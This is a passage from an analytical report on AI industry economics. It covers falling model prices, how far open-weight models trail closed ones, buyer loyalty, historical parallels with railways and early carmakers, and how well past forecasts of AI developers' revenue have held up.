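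The OECD's price index fell nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, which means that prices roughly halved every year. The index adjusts for quality. Suppose a model that scores 50 on a set of tests costs $10 per million tokens, and a year later another model with the same score costs $5. The quality-adjusted price has halved, even if the best model on sale still costs $10. The index uses prices per token for models that customers reach through the cloud, so it doesn't cover subscriptions such as ChatGPT's.

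The OECD also counts the developers on what it calls the AI economic frontier, which consists of the cheapest model on sale each month at each level of quality. It measures quality as a weighted average of scores on common industry tests. If model A scores 60 and costs $10, B scores 40 and costs $1, and C scores 35 and costs $2, then A and B are on the frontier, but C is not because B is better and cheaper. The number of developers on the frontier rose from two to eight in about three years, and they typically stayed there for only a few months. But a developer can reach the frontier with a cheap model of middling quality, so the number competing for the most demanding customers may be far smaller than eight.

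Usage has shifted as quickly as test scores. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one account. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 handled about 60% of its traffic that month, up from about 30% in September. None of the ten had been released in February. Anthropic's share peaked at 50% early in the year, Google's rose to just over 40% by midyear, and Elon Musk's xAI took the lead after launching a cheap coding model in August.

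Most OpenRouter customers are app developers and start-ups, and the service exists to make switching easy, so these figures probably overstate how readily a bank or hospital would change models. OpenRouter also handles just under 1% of the market, according to Nagle and Yue (2025).

Although quality-adjusted prices fell, the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid for the text they sent to models stayed close to $1 per million tokens throughout 2025, while they moved to better models. Developers of closed models, whose weights are secret, rarely cut the price of an existing model. They usually replaced it with a better one at a similar price, as Anthropic did when Claude 4 Sonnet followed Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A developer can therefore maintain its price per token while the price of any given level of quality falls rapidly, but only if it keeps improving its models.

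### The lag of open-weight models

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, limit what developers of closed models can charge. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far they trail closed models on an index of test scores from the company Artificial Analysis. For each major open-weight model, Raschka found the first day when a publicly available closed model had reached the same score.

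The best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier lags at release were 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, with no clear trend.

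Other measures give longer lags.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | One index of test scores, 3 December 2026 | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Its own index of test scores, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of the tasks that models can complete | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private tests | 8–10 months |

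The difference between public and private tests in *How far behind are open models?* matters most to customers. Developers can train on published questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises their models' scores without making the models more useful. A customer's own work is more like a private test, because it is not in any model's training data. Three months is therefore probably too short an estimate of how long a customer would notice that open models are behind.

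Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) suggests that open models could soon catch up with closed ones. It measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so open models were about 4.4 months behind. For open models, it doubles every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, though small errors in either rate would change that date a great deal. Epoch AI's average gap is eight points on its index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

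Closed developers also compete with one another, and the gaps between them can be even smaller. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that in October the leading models of three rival developers, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, all scored 53 on another Artificial Analysis index. Kimi scored 55 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.

### How buyers respond to price

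Demirer and colleagues estimated how strongly buyers respond to price by comparing companies that run the same open-weight model for customers. In late 2025, at least ten such companies offered each of the 14 most widely available open models, often at very different prices. Since the model is identical, its quality can't explain why customers choose one company over another. A company that charged 1% less handled about 1.1% more text, a price elasticity of about −1.1.

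At an elasticity of −1, a price cut leaves revenue unchanged because customers buy enough more to offset it. At −1.1, an 80% price cut would raise a company's revenue by less than 20%. The response of the whole market must be weaker, because a company that cuts its price takes some of its new business from others. If the market's elasticity were −0.5, the same cut would reduce total spending by 55%. Some of the measured response also comes from OpenRouter's software, which can choose a cheaper company automatically.

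These estimates make it harder to explain the growth in developers' revenue by price alone. Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, so most of the increase probably came from new customers and from uses that earlier models couldn't handle. Demirer and colleagues measured day-to-day responses to price, but they expect that lower prices could raise usage much more over several years, as companies work out how to use AI.

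Most buyers have been willing to pay more for closed models. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same test scores. Yet open models' share of OpenRouter's traffic rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August and fell back to 25% by December, although the paper's introduction puts it below 30% throughout. Nagle and Yue found that closed models handled 80% of the tokens at about six times the average price of open ones, which implies that closed models received about 96% of the money.

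Buyers may be paying for qualities that tests miss, such as reliability, privacy or support, or they may distrust unfamiliar models. Many also don't need the best model. Customers used models with much higher average test scores for programming than for translation, and in every month of 2025 most traffic went to models well below the frontier.

Open models seem to have gained ground in 2026. They reached 29% of the volume on the cloud platform Vercel by July, according to a company report that Peterson cites. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that the head of the software company Kong that month blamed the cost of flagship models for a surge in open-weight use. But the best open models aren't always cheap. Willison writes that Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output, the same as OpenAI's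 GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Other companies have been free to undercut Moonshot since it released the weights.

### What holds customers

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OpenRouter fell by almost as many tokens as use of the new model rose. Use of OpenAI's and Google's main models barely changed. Claude users were apparently loyal to Claude, and few users of rival models switched to the new version, though it was among the best available.

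xAI's coding model made a different kind of gain. Its share grew at the expense of Google and Anthropic, but Demirer and colleagues saw no immediate switch away from existing models when it came out. Much of its traffic must have been new work. A developer can therefore keep its existing customers and still lose its lead, because new projects go to someone else. In a market that grows this fast, the new projects soon outweigh the old ones.

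Companies that buy AI through Microsoft's cloud also concentrate their use. Between mid-2023 and mid-2025, the fraction that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to 50%, but most of the firms using several models still sent more than 90% of their usage to one. Demirer and colleagues think these firms were mostly experimenting. The data can't show whether firms were loyal to a developer, because OpenAI made the only widely used closed models on Microsoft's cloud at the time, and a firm could buy Claude elsewhere.

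PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a research note for investors, makes the strongest claim for integration. It estimates that a lead on tests loses half its value in six to twelve months, a decay rate of 50–75% a year, compared with the 20% that Nordhaus assumed. PitchBook argues that customers stay anyway because they have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into the systems they use to test and release software and to comply with regulations, and replacing the model would not undo that work. PitchBook puts the tool's share of the business coding market at 54%. The argument is plausible for a large company with strict procedures, but AI agents could also make it easier to switch suppliers by doing much of the work.

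Consumers' choices depend even less on which model is best. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* reports a forecast by the research firm Emarketer that 36.6% of American internet users would use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4% Gemini and 5.4% Claude. Anthropic has some of the best models and higher revenue than OpenAI, but it sells mostly to businesses. Habit and Google's ability to put Gemini in front of its existing users probably influence consumers more than test scores do. But most people who use several chatbots pay for none of them, so a firm with a large audience can't necessarily charge it.

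### Why the same facts fit both readings

People who expect users to keep most of the value can take this evidence to mean that any task a closed model does at a high price today will be available from an open model for much less within a year. Those who expect the leading platforms to win can accept this and still argue that closed models will be doing more valuable tasks by then. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" for this reason.

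Developers of closed AI models could lose most requests to open models and still receive most of the money. An AI investor told Axios that they expected open models eventually to handle 95% of companies' requests, leaving 5% for developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Mozilla's technology chief told Axios that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine work. If closed models cost 50 times as much per request, their developers would receive about 72% of the money spent on requests. At ten times the price they would receive about 34%, and at the same price, 5%.

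Forecasters therefore can't infer much about revenue from the volume of work that moves to open models unless they also know the prices. Mozilla's earlier finding that open models do about a third of the world's AI work for 4% of the spending could mean that closed developers keep the profitable tasks, or that customers have been slow to notice how good the cheaper models are and will switch when their budgets tighten.

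The lag may change, because it depends on companies such as Moonshot continuing to give away models that cost a great deal to train. Peterson points out that they may stop, particularly if they get close to the frontier and could earn more by keeping their models closed. If they stopped, closed developers would face fewer competitors even though rivals' models were just as good.

### What would separate the two readings

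Profit margins are the most direct evidence, but they are hard to interpret while developers are growing. Suppose a developer spends $5 billion on a model in one year. The next year, it earns $10 billion of gross profit from that model and spends $15 billion training a successor. The first model earned twice what it cost, but the company reports a loss of $5 billion for the second year.

The difference disappears once spending on training stops growing. If the developer can hold that spending at $15 billion and still keep its customers and prices, the profit was real. If it has to keep spending more to avoid losing them, training is an unavoidable cost of staying in business, like a shop's rent. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 is encouraging for the platform view because it remained after paying for training. But Anthropic earned it when computing was scarce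 and no developer could serve unlimited demand at a lower price.

Forecasters would learn more from what customers do after a rival overtakes their supplier. The third quarter of 2026 was a rough test. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's models fell behind in practical quality, with users disliking several versions of Claude Opus while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell to less than a third of its earlier rate, while OpenAI's more than doubled. New spending seems to have responded to quality within a few months. Yet Anthropic still added more revenue than OpenAI, so its existing customers can't have left in large numbers. Some people blame Anthropic's slowdown on the season, and one quarter is too short for a company to replace a supplier built into its software.

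Forecasters need to know how much last year's customers spend this year, which total revenue doesn't show. Anthropic has reported a twelvefold rise in the number of customers that each bring in at least $100,000 a year, but that could happen whether old customers stayed or new ones replaced them. The fourfold rise in the text that existing ChatGPT Enterprise customers received is closer to what forecasters need, but it measures use rather than spending and doesn't show what those customers bought from OpenAI's rivals. The case for lasting profits would be much stronger if customers who could leave without penalty kept increasing their spending, without large discounts, after a competitor had clearly surpassed their supplier.

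AI that speeds up AI research could widen the gap between developers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed developers will gain an advantage from training their models directly on users' feedback, which makers of downloadable models may never see. If either effect were strong, the leaders should pull away from both open models and weaker closed rivals. But Raschka's lags have not consistently lengthened since 2024, and in October 2026 three rivals had the same score.

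Lags between public models might not show the change, though. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released. A developer that kept its best model for its own research and sold an older one could have a growing lead while its public products stayed three months ahead. Anthropic has already limited its Mythos models to selected companies for security reasons, and the OECD worries that such selective access could give those companies an unfair advantage. A lag of the same length is also worth more when progress speeds up, so a wider gap between the best and second-best models, in what customers can do with them and will pay for them, would be better evidence than a longer lag.

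## How past forecasts of technology winners turned out

Investors and forecasters have a poor record of predicting which firms would profit from new technologies. They have done somewhat better at predicting how far a technology would spread and which layer of an industry would earn the most.

### Whether fast growth lasts

Investors have priced AI developers for many years of fast growth, at more than 40% a year for a decade in Peterson's main case. In *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (2003), Louis Chan, Jason Karceski and Josef Lakonishok examined how long fast growth lasted among American listed companies from 1951 to 1998. Each year they split the companies at the median growth rate and counted how many stayed in the faster half for several years in a row. If growth were pure luck, one company in 32 would do so for five years.

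Fast profit growth continued about as often as it would by luck. Fast sales growth lasted longer, but most of that persistence did not carry over to profits. Stock analysts' forecasts weren't much help either. The companies they expected to grow fastest, at more than 20% a year over five years, typically grew at about half that rate or less. Share prices were also a weak guide, because investors paid high prices for companies that had grown quickly in the past, and many of those companies then slowed down.

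The study gives some reason to expect an AI developer with rapidly growing revenue to keep growing, but little reason to expect the same of its profits. However, it covers all industries, and very few of its companies can have resembled today's AI developers. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), technology companies with more than $1 billion of revenue very rarely grow by over 100% a year. OpenAI and Anthropic have both done so.

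### How few shares produce most of the gains

In *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?* (2018), the finance professor Hendrik Bessembinder measured how much more American stocks had earned for their owners than the same money would have made in Treasury bills. About 25,300 companies together produced a net gain over Treasury bills of nearly $35 trillion between 1926 and 2016. The top 4% of companies accounted for all of it, because the gains and losses of the rest cancelled out, and just 90 companies accounted for half. Someone who picked ten of the companies at random would have had about a 3.5% chance of owning any of the 90.

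His 2023 update covers 28,114 stocks and $55 trillion of gains through the end of 2022. About 59% of the stocks left their owners worse off than Treasury bills would have.

Some of the biggest winners had earlier looked like failures. Apple, which ranked second in the 2018 study, was close to bankruptcy in 1997. General Motors, also in the top ten, became the world's largest carmaker after its bankers had twice forced out its founder.

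These figures measure shareholders' gains, which depend on the price they paid as well as on the company's profits. A company can earn large profits for decades while its shares disappoint investors who paid for even larger ones. Many buyers of technology shares learned this after the dot-com boom that Nordhaus analysed. Forecasting which AI firms will be profitable is therefore easier than beating the market.

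### British railways

In the 1840s, British investors were right that railways would transform the country, but most of them lost money. The best established lines were paying dividends of around 10%, and promoters of new lines promised similar returns. Railway shares roughly doubled in price between 1843 and 1845, and in 1846 Parliament passed 272 acts authorising new railways. By 1850 the shares had lost about two thirds of their peak value, and companies never built about a third of the lines Parliament had approved.

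The historian and mathematician Andrew Odlyzko argues in *Collective Hallucinations and Inefficient Markets* (2010) that investors could have foreseen that new railway lines would not earn the income they expected. Reliable traffic and revenue figures available at the time showed that people would not spend enough on rail travel. Odlyzko compares required revenue with plausible demand, much as Peterson does for OpenAI and Anthropic.

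In *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (2012), Gareth Campbell finds that railway shares were priced reasonably for the dividends companies were paying. He also finds that investors judged the next year or two fairly well but failed to foresee how far dividends would fall once the new lines opened. If Campbell is right, a mania can happen without foolish investors, because sensible people can also extrapolate too far from a few good years. Anyone valuing an AI developer whose cash flow lies mostly after 2036 could make the same mistake.

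The railways were a great success, but the railway companies did much less well. The network grew from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to about 6,000 in 1850. Tim Leunig estimated in *Time is Money* (2006) that by the eve of the First World War the money and time passengers saved were worth about 14% of national income. Brian Mitchell, David Chambers and Nick Crafts found in *How Good Was the Profitability of British Railways, 1870–1912?* (2011) that the major railways' return on capital was generally below the cost of capital after the mid-1870s.

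Regulation as well as competition limited railway profits. From 1894, the law made it hard for railways to raise their freight charges, so politics partly determined how the gains were divided. Decades of mergers left customers with fewer railways to choose from but didn't make the owners rich. In 1923 the government combined the roughly 120 remaining companies into four.

Railway suppliers had mixed results. The contractor Thomas Brassey had built about a third of Britain's railways by 1847 and left a fortune of several million pounds when he died in 1870. His rival Samuel Morton Peto accepted railway companies' shares and bonds as payment for his work, and his firm collapsed when credit became scarce in 1866. Both men were in the right part of the industry, but Peto had tied his income to his customers' success, as Google, Amazon and Broadcom have partly done by financing Anthropic.

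### The early American car industry

Unlike railways, cars made a few firms extremely profitable, but investors would have struggled to identify them early on. It wasn't even clear which kind of car would win. American firms built about 4,200 cars in 1900, and fewer than 1,000 ran on petrol. The rest were steam or electric.

One of the largest early bets was on electric taxis. The Electric Vehicle Company, backed by the financier William Whitney, planned to run thousands of them in American cities and was briefly the country's largest carmaker. It went bankrupt in 1907. David Kirsch tells its story in *The Electric Vehicle and the Burden of History* (2000). The company had also acquired a patent that supposedly covered all petrol cars, and many carmakers paid royalties on it. Ford won a court case over the patent in 1911, so even a legal claim on the winning technology didn't give investors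 a lasting share of its profits.

In *The Capabilities of New Firms and the Evolution of the US Automobile Industry* (2002), the economist Steven Klepper tracked the number of US carmakers. More than 500 firms entered the industry in its first 20 years. The number of producers peaked at about 270 in 1909 and had fallen below ten by the early 1940s, when General Motors, Ford and Chrysler sold more than 80% of the cars. An investor in 1909 couldn't have bought shares in all three, because Chrysler wasn't founded until 1925.

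Investors who picked the winners did very well. The Ford Motor Company started in 1903 with $28,000 in cash, and in 1919 the Ford family bought out the other shareholders for about $106 million, on top of years of dividends. Car buyers also gained a great deal, as the price of a Model T fell from $850 in 1908 to less than $300 by the mid-1920s. Ford made its early fortune while cutting prices, so falling prices for AI models don't prove that no developer can become rich.

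Klepper also found that carmakers lasted longer if their founders had worked for a leading carmaker or had run a business in a related industry, such as making carriages or bicycles. Anthropic fits this pattern because former OpenAI researchers founded it in 2021 (The Straits Times, *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO*, 2026). But many carmakers with experienced founders also failed, so the pattern could improve a forecaster's odds without identifying the winner.

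Railways and cars show two different ways a forecast can fail. Railway investors misjudged how profitable a whole layer would be, and Odlyzko thinks they had enough information to know better. Car investors could have been right about the industry's profits and still have picked one of the hundreds of firms that disappeared. Two industries can't establish a general rule, though, and historians study these two because they turned out to be important. An account of container shipping has the same problem.

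### Forecasts of AI revenue for 2025

Several predictions about AI developers have been precise enough to score. The best documented ones, about the combined run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI at the end of 2025, were all far too low.

| Forecast | When | Forecasters | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2025 survey | November 2024 to January 2025 | up to 421 | $16 billion |
| Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI forecasting | December 2024 | 1 | $17 billion |
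| Metaculus, a forecasting website | February 2025 | 9 | $18.2 billion |
| Actual figure | December 2025 | | about $30.5 billion |

The Metaculus forecasters were a small group from the community of a student AI safety team at Harvard. They put half of their probability between $13.8 billion and $26.2 billion, according to Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2025). The outcome fell above that range, to which they had given a 25% chance, with about 5% on anything above $40 billion. One result in the upper quarter doesn't show that a forecast was bad, but the group's median was $12 billion too low, even though the forecast was made less than a year ahead.

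Forecasters did better on a longer-running version of the question. Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) accepted forecasts until the end of December 2025, and its 13 forecasters estimated $29.8 billion. They presumably arrived at this figure late in the year, when the companies' announcements had revealed most of the answer.

The AI 2025 survey is more informative because it asked the same people about both technology and money. AI Digest ran the survey and recruited respondents mainly through social media and its newsletter. Most of those with experience in AI had five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The respondents were among the people most optimistic about AI progress.

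Forecasters predicted the technology well. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the best scores AI systems reached by the end of 2025. On a set of hard mathematics problems, they predicted 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. On a set of machine-learning research tasks, where 1 is roughly an expert's level, they predicted 1.1 and the actual score was 1.13. They were less accurate about cybersecurity, where they predicted 62% and the best model scored 82%. Revenue was almost twice what they had forecast.

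Part of this error came from the survey itself. Respondents saw a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Their median forecast implied that revenue would grow to 3.4 times its starting level in a year. The same growth from the correct figure would have given about $22 billion. The outdated figure explains about 40% of the miss, and the rest came from underestimating growth, because revenue actually reached about 4.8 times its starting level. Some respondents may also have confused revenue for the whole year with the run rate in December, but Epoch AI thinks most did not.

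Cotra ranked third among all respondents and still missed by $13.5 billion. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that she had been too optimistic about most test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. AI enthusiasts are usually accused of the opposite, overrating how useful the technology is.

### Forecasts for 2026

Cotra also forecast the three companies' combined run rate in December 2026. Her median was $110 billion, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. She described this as roughly a fivefold rise, but $110 billion is only 3.6 times the 2025 figure, and five times would be about $152 billion.

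The latest figures are above her median. Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion on 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), and OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November. Together they total about $131 billion, excluding xAI, whose revenue You and Bye put below $1 billion before SpaceX bought it.

Differences in how the companies count revenue make the total uncertain by more than xAI's entire revenue. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains why news reports in September put OpenAI's run rate at $70 billion. That figure counted OpenAI's sales through partners by Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies. The combined total by that method would be about $151 billion, assuming OpenAI's sales haven't changed since. Cotra's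 forecast looks considerably low by Anthropic's method and slightly low by OpenAI's, but both totals are well inside her range.

Forecasts of total AI revenue have been too low two years in a row because growth sped up when most people expected it to slow. You and Bye calculate that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.1 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and grew at an annual rate of 7.5 times in the first part of 2026. They warned in August that growth might already be slowing within the year, and it has slowed. The combined run rate has risen by only about a quarter since their estimate of $105 billion, which is equivalent to roughly doubling in a year.

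### Forecasts for individual developers

Errors were larger when forecasters divided the total between companies. In February 2026, analysts writing for SiliconANGLE (2026) projected that OpenAI would earn nearly $40 billion in revenue that year and Anthropic about half as much. The table compares their forecast with an estimate of actual revenue, which is each company's revenue for the first nine months plus a fourth quarter at its latest run rate.

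| | Forecast for 2026 | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | nearly $40 billion | about $35 billion |
| Anthropic | $15–20 billion | about $53 billion |
| Both | $55–60 billion | about $88 billion |

The analysts' total was too low by a third or more, but their split of it between companies was much further off. They expected OpenAI to earn at least twice as much as Anthropic, but OpenAI will probably earn about two thirds as much. Their forecast for OpenAI alone was quite good, but an investor who used it to choose between the two companies would have chosen the slower-growing one.

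Anthropic's own projection was also too low. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI was budgeting for growth of about 2.2 times in 2026 and that Anthropic projected four times or less. From run rates of roughly $21 billion and $9 billion at the end of 2025, that growth would have taken OpenAI to about $46 billion and Anthropic to at most $36 billion. OpenAI reached $50 billion by November, and Anthropic reached $81 billion by October, more than twice the most it had projected. Companies often give investors cautious projections, so Anthropic's may not have been its best guess.

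Epoch AI extended the revenue trends of Anthropic and OpenAI and expected Anthropic to take the lead in 2026 or 2027. Amodei told a Fortune journalist in December 2025 that this was perhaps the most likely outcome within a year, according to Fortune (2026). By May 2026, Anthropic's run rate was $47 billion, well ahead of OpenAI's. Amodei had private information and an obvious reason to predict this, but Epoch AI used a simple extrapolation that anyone could have checked. So forecasters can sometimes identify the faster-growing firm a few months ahead.

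The trend can also mislead forecasters quickly. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, cites an October Bloomberg report that OpenAI, after its growth sped up in the third quarter, expected a run rate of $70 billion by the end of the year. The run rate has since stayed at about $50 billion. Unless the target used a more generous accounting method, OpenAI would need 40% more revenue in December alone to reach it. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that insiders blame customers who haven't increased their spending, after a disappointing launch for its GPT-6.2 model. OpenAI knows more about its own sales than any outside forecaster, yet its forecast for the next three months appears to have been far off.

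These forecasts were all about revenue rather than economic profit, so even a perfect score would be little evidence of skill at predicting value capture.

### A mixed scorecard

Forecasts about AI in general have a similar record. The annual State of AI Report, which the investor Nathan Benaich started in 2018, ends with predictions for the following year and grades for the previous ones. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong, according to the report's *The Calls We Got Right*. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones.

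State of AI Report grades its own predictions, and a success rate means little without knowing how likely each prediction was beforehand. One success bears directly on profit. In 2024 the report predicted that Nvidia's challengers would fail to weaken its position meaningfully, and this proved correct a year later. Predicting that a dominant company will still be dominant in a year is usually safe. In the same round, the report predicted that investment in humanoid robots would fall, but it more than doubled, from $1.4 billion to $3 billion.

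### Two claims from 2023

In January 2023, less than two months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Matt Bornstein, Guido Appenzeller and Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published *Who Owns the Generative AI Platform?*, the first widely read attempt to forecast how AI profits would be divided. They judged that suppliers of chips and cloud computing were receiving most of the money. Application firms were growing quickly but had trouble keeping customers and earning good margins. Model developers had made the market possible, but most had not reached a large commercial scale.

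Bornstein and colleagues' view of infrastructure and applications has held up well. Nvidia's data centre revenue was about $3.8 billion in the quarter to October 2022 and $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, 28 times as much. In Exponential View's estimate for early 2026, data centre operators also kept far more of customers' spending than application firms did. However, Bornstein and colleagues deserve credit more for describing the market accurately as it stood than for forecasting it, because they saw no lasting advantage in any layer and did not claim to know where profits would end up.

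Their picture of model developers is out of date, now that Anthropic and OpenAI sell AI on such a large scale.

Knowing the right layer also wouldn't have been enough to pick a profitable firm. Nvidia and CoreWeave both belong to the infrastructure layer that the essay favoured, but CoreWeave still made a net loss in the third quarter of 2026.

The second claim came from a leaked memo by a Google engineer, *We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI*, which the research firm SemiAnalysis published in May 2023. A moat is an advantage that keeps competitors away. Volunteers had been quickly improving Meta's Llama model at very little cost since it leaked that March. The engineer argued that open models would soon match closed ones, and that customers wouldn't pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good.

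The engineer's forecast was partly right about the technology, since open models have stayed within months of the best closed ones. It has been wrong so far about money, because almost all customer spending still goes to closed models. But the claim depended on open models matching closed ones, which they have not quite done. If they caught up and customers kept paying for closed models anyway, that would be much stronger evidence against the claim.

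According to the memo, neither Google nor OpenAI was in a position to win, and Meta was the clear winner because so many outsiders were improving its model for free. By December 2026, Meta no longer led even among open models, where Moonshot had overtaken it. OpenAI did lose its lead in revenue, but to Anthropic, which keeps its models closed.

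## Why forecasts of winners are hard to test

Forecasters could soon check their predictions of AI developers' 2025 revenue because the companies' figures became public. But nobody publishes how much of AI's value each firm keeps, so two people who disagree about who will profit from AI can still disagree ten years later.

### Measuring the share

To measure the value that AI creates, economists would have to compare the economy with one that had no AI, which nobody can observe. Suppose American output, now about $30 trillion a year, grows by 2.5% a year for ten years, and AI developers earn $150 billion of economic profit in the United States in the tenth year. If output would have grown by 2.0% a year without AI, then AI adds about $1.8 trillion to output that year, and the developers' profit is 8% of that. If output would have grown by 2.3% a year, AI adds about $740 billion and their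 share is 20%. No data can show which growth rate without AI is right, so a forecaster who predicted 8% and one who predicted 20% could both claim success.

Profit from AI is also hard to measure when a company sells many things. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have at least $100 billion of revenue in 2027, and forecasters put the chance at 55%. DeepMind is part of Google, so someone would have to decide how much of Google's revenue it had earned. The same problem arises with SpaceX, which owns xAI. Tangermann (2026) points out in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* that SpaceX's rocket business makes it hard to compare with Anthropic. SpaceX's market value fell from $2.1 trillion in June to about $1.95 trillion in November, according to ABC News, but it's impossible to tell from the share price how much of the fall had to do with AI.

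A question writer could count only companies that earn more than half of their revenue from AI. That would make the answer clear, but it would exclude Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which many people expect to be among the winners.

### Waiting for the answer

Acemoglu's first forecast runs to 2034, Bain's to 2035 and Peterson's calculation to 2036. Even 2036 would be too early to judge OpenAI's and Anthropic's valuations, because about three quarters of the value in Peterson's main case comes later. Peterson assumes that the companies' cash flow grows by 2% a year after 2036, which nobody can check until the 2040s at the earliest. If it stopped growing, the companies would need $3.16 trillion of revenue in 2036, instead of $2.79 trillion, to justify their valuations.

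Judging a forecast early can give the wrong answer. In early 1969, SeaLand's owners would have counted among the winners from container shipping, but a few years later overcapacity ruined the industry's profits.

Companies also change before forecasts can be checked. SpaceX bought xAI after people had begun forecasting the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The purchase matters little for the total because xAI's revenue was small, but a merger between large firms could make a forecasting question meaningless. If Anthropic builds its own data centres and earns most of its profit from them, forecasters will disagree about whether an AI developer or a supplier of computing won.

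A company can also stop publishing the information that a question depends on. The AI 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for its models' ability to persuade people. According to Epoch AI, the median forecaster gave this a 40% chance. OpenAI then removed persuasion from its risk framework, so the question was never resolved.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast of large profits can help a company earn them. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each. If the buyers had been optimistic enough to pay the first day's closing price of $97.17, the company would have raised about $14 billion more, exceeding what it spent on computing in the third quarter. It could have used that money to train better models and serve more customers.

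Optimism about profits can also reduce them, as it did when British investors in the 1840s financed so many railway lines that dividends fell. If AI suppliers' profits collapse in 2030, it will be hard to tell whether the forecasts were wrong from the start or became wrong because investors believed them and built too much.

Many forecasters gain when others believe them. Amodei runs Anthropic, and Tunguz invests in start-ups. Benaich (2025) published his predictions in *State of AI Report 2025* with Air Street Capital, an investment firm. These forecasters may still be right, and some know far more than outsiders do. But an investor who expects a company to fail usually just doesn't buy its shares, and has little reason to write about it. Published forecasts are therefore probably more optimistic than investors as a group are.

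Forecasts without probabilities are even harder to check. When the State of AI Report predicted that challengers wouldn't make "any meaningful dent" in Nvidia's position, it didn't say how likely this was or how large a dent would be meaningful. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, assigns probabilities to the report's next set of predictions. Its author also opened betting markets on them, but still had to rely mainly on the report's own grades to decide who won.

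One of those predictions is that a major retailer will make more than 5% of its online sales through AI agents that buy on customers' behalf, and that advertising spending linked to AI agents will reach $5 billion. If only one part comes true, the prediction is false, but a lenient grader could call it partly right.

### How much one result shows

Even with a clear question and an honest grader, one result is weak evidence of who the better forecaster is. Suppose two people forecast which company will earn the most economic profit from AI in 2036. One gives the eventual winner a 60% chance and the other gives it 30%. The result was twice as likely under the first person's forecast, so someone who had trusted both equally would now think there was a 67% chance that the first had the better probabilities.

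More questions would help. Suppose the same two people answer a series of unrelated yes-or-no questions, and each time the first says 60% and the second says 30%. Each "yes" doubles the odds in the first person's favour. Each "no" multiplies them by 0.4/0.7, or 0.57, because the second person thought "no" more likely. If 60% is the right probability, the average effect is easiest to calculate with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

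```
average gain per question = 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.7)
                          = 0.416 − 0.224
                          = 0.192

questions needed for 20 to 1 = ln(20) / 0.192
                             = 2.996 / 0.192
                             ≈ 16
```

Sixteen questions are enough to reach 20 to 1 only on average. Ten "yes" answers out of 16 would bring the odds to about 36 to 1, but nine would bring them to only about 10 to 1. The chance of getting at least ten is 53%. For a 90% chance of reaching 20 to 1, both people would need to answer about 45 questions. If the second person said 50% instead of 30%, the two people would need about 150 questions to reach 20 to 1 on average.

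*AI forecasting in 2026* gives the results for four consecutive quarters of a contest of this kind between professional forecasters and AI forecasting programs. The professionals scored higher in every quarter, but in the last quarter of 2024 the gap was small enough that it could have been luck (p = 0.079).

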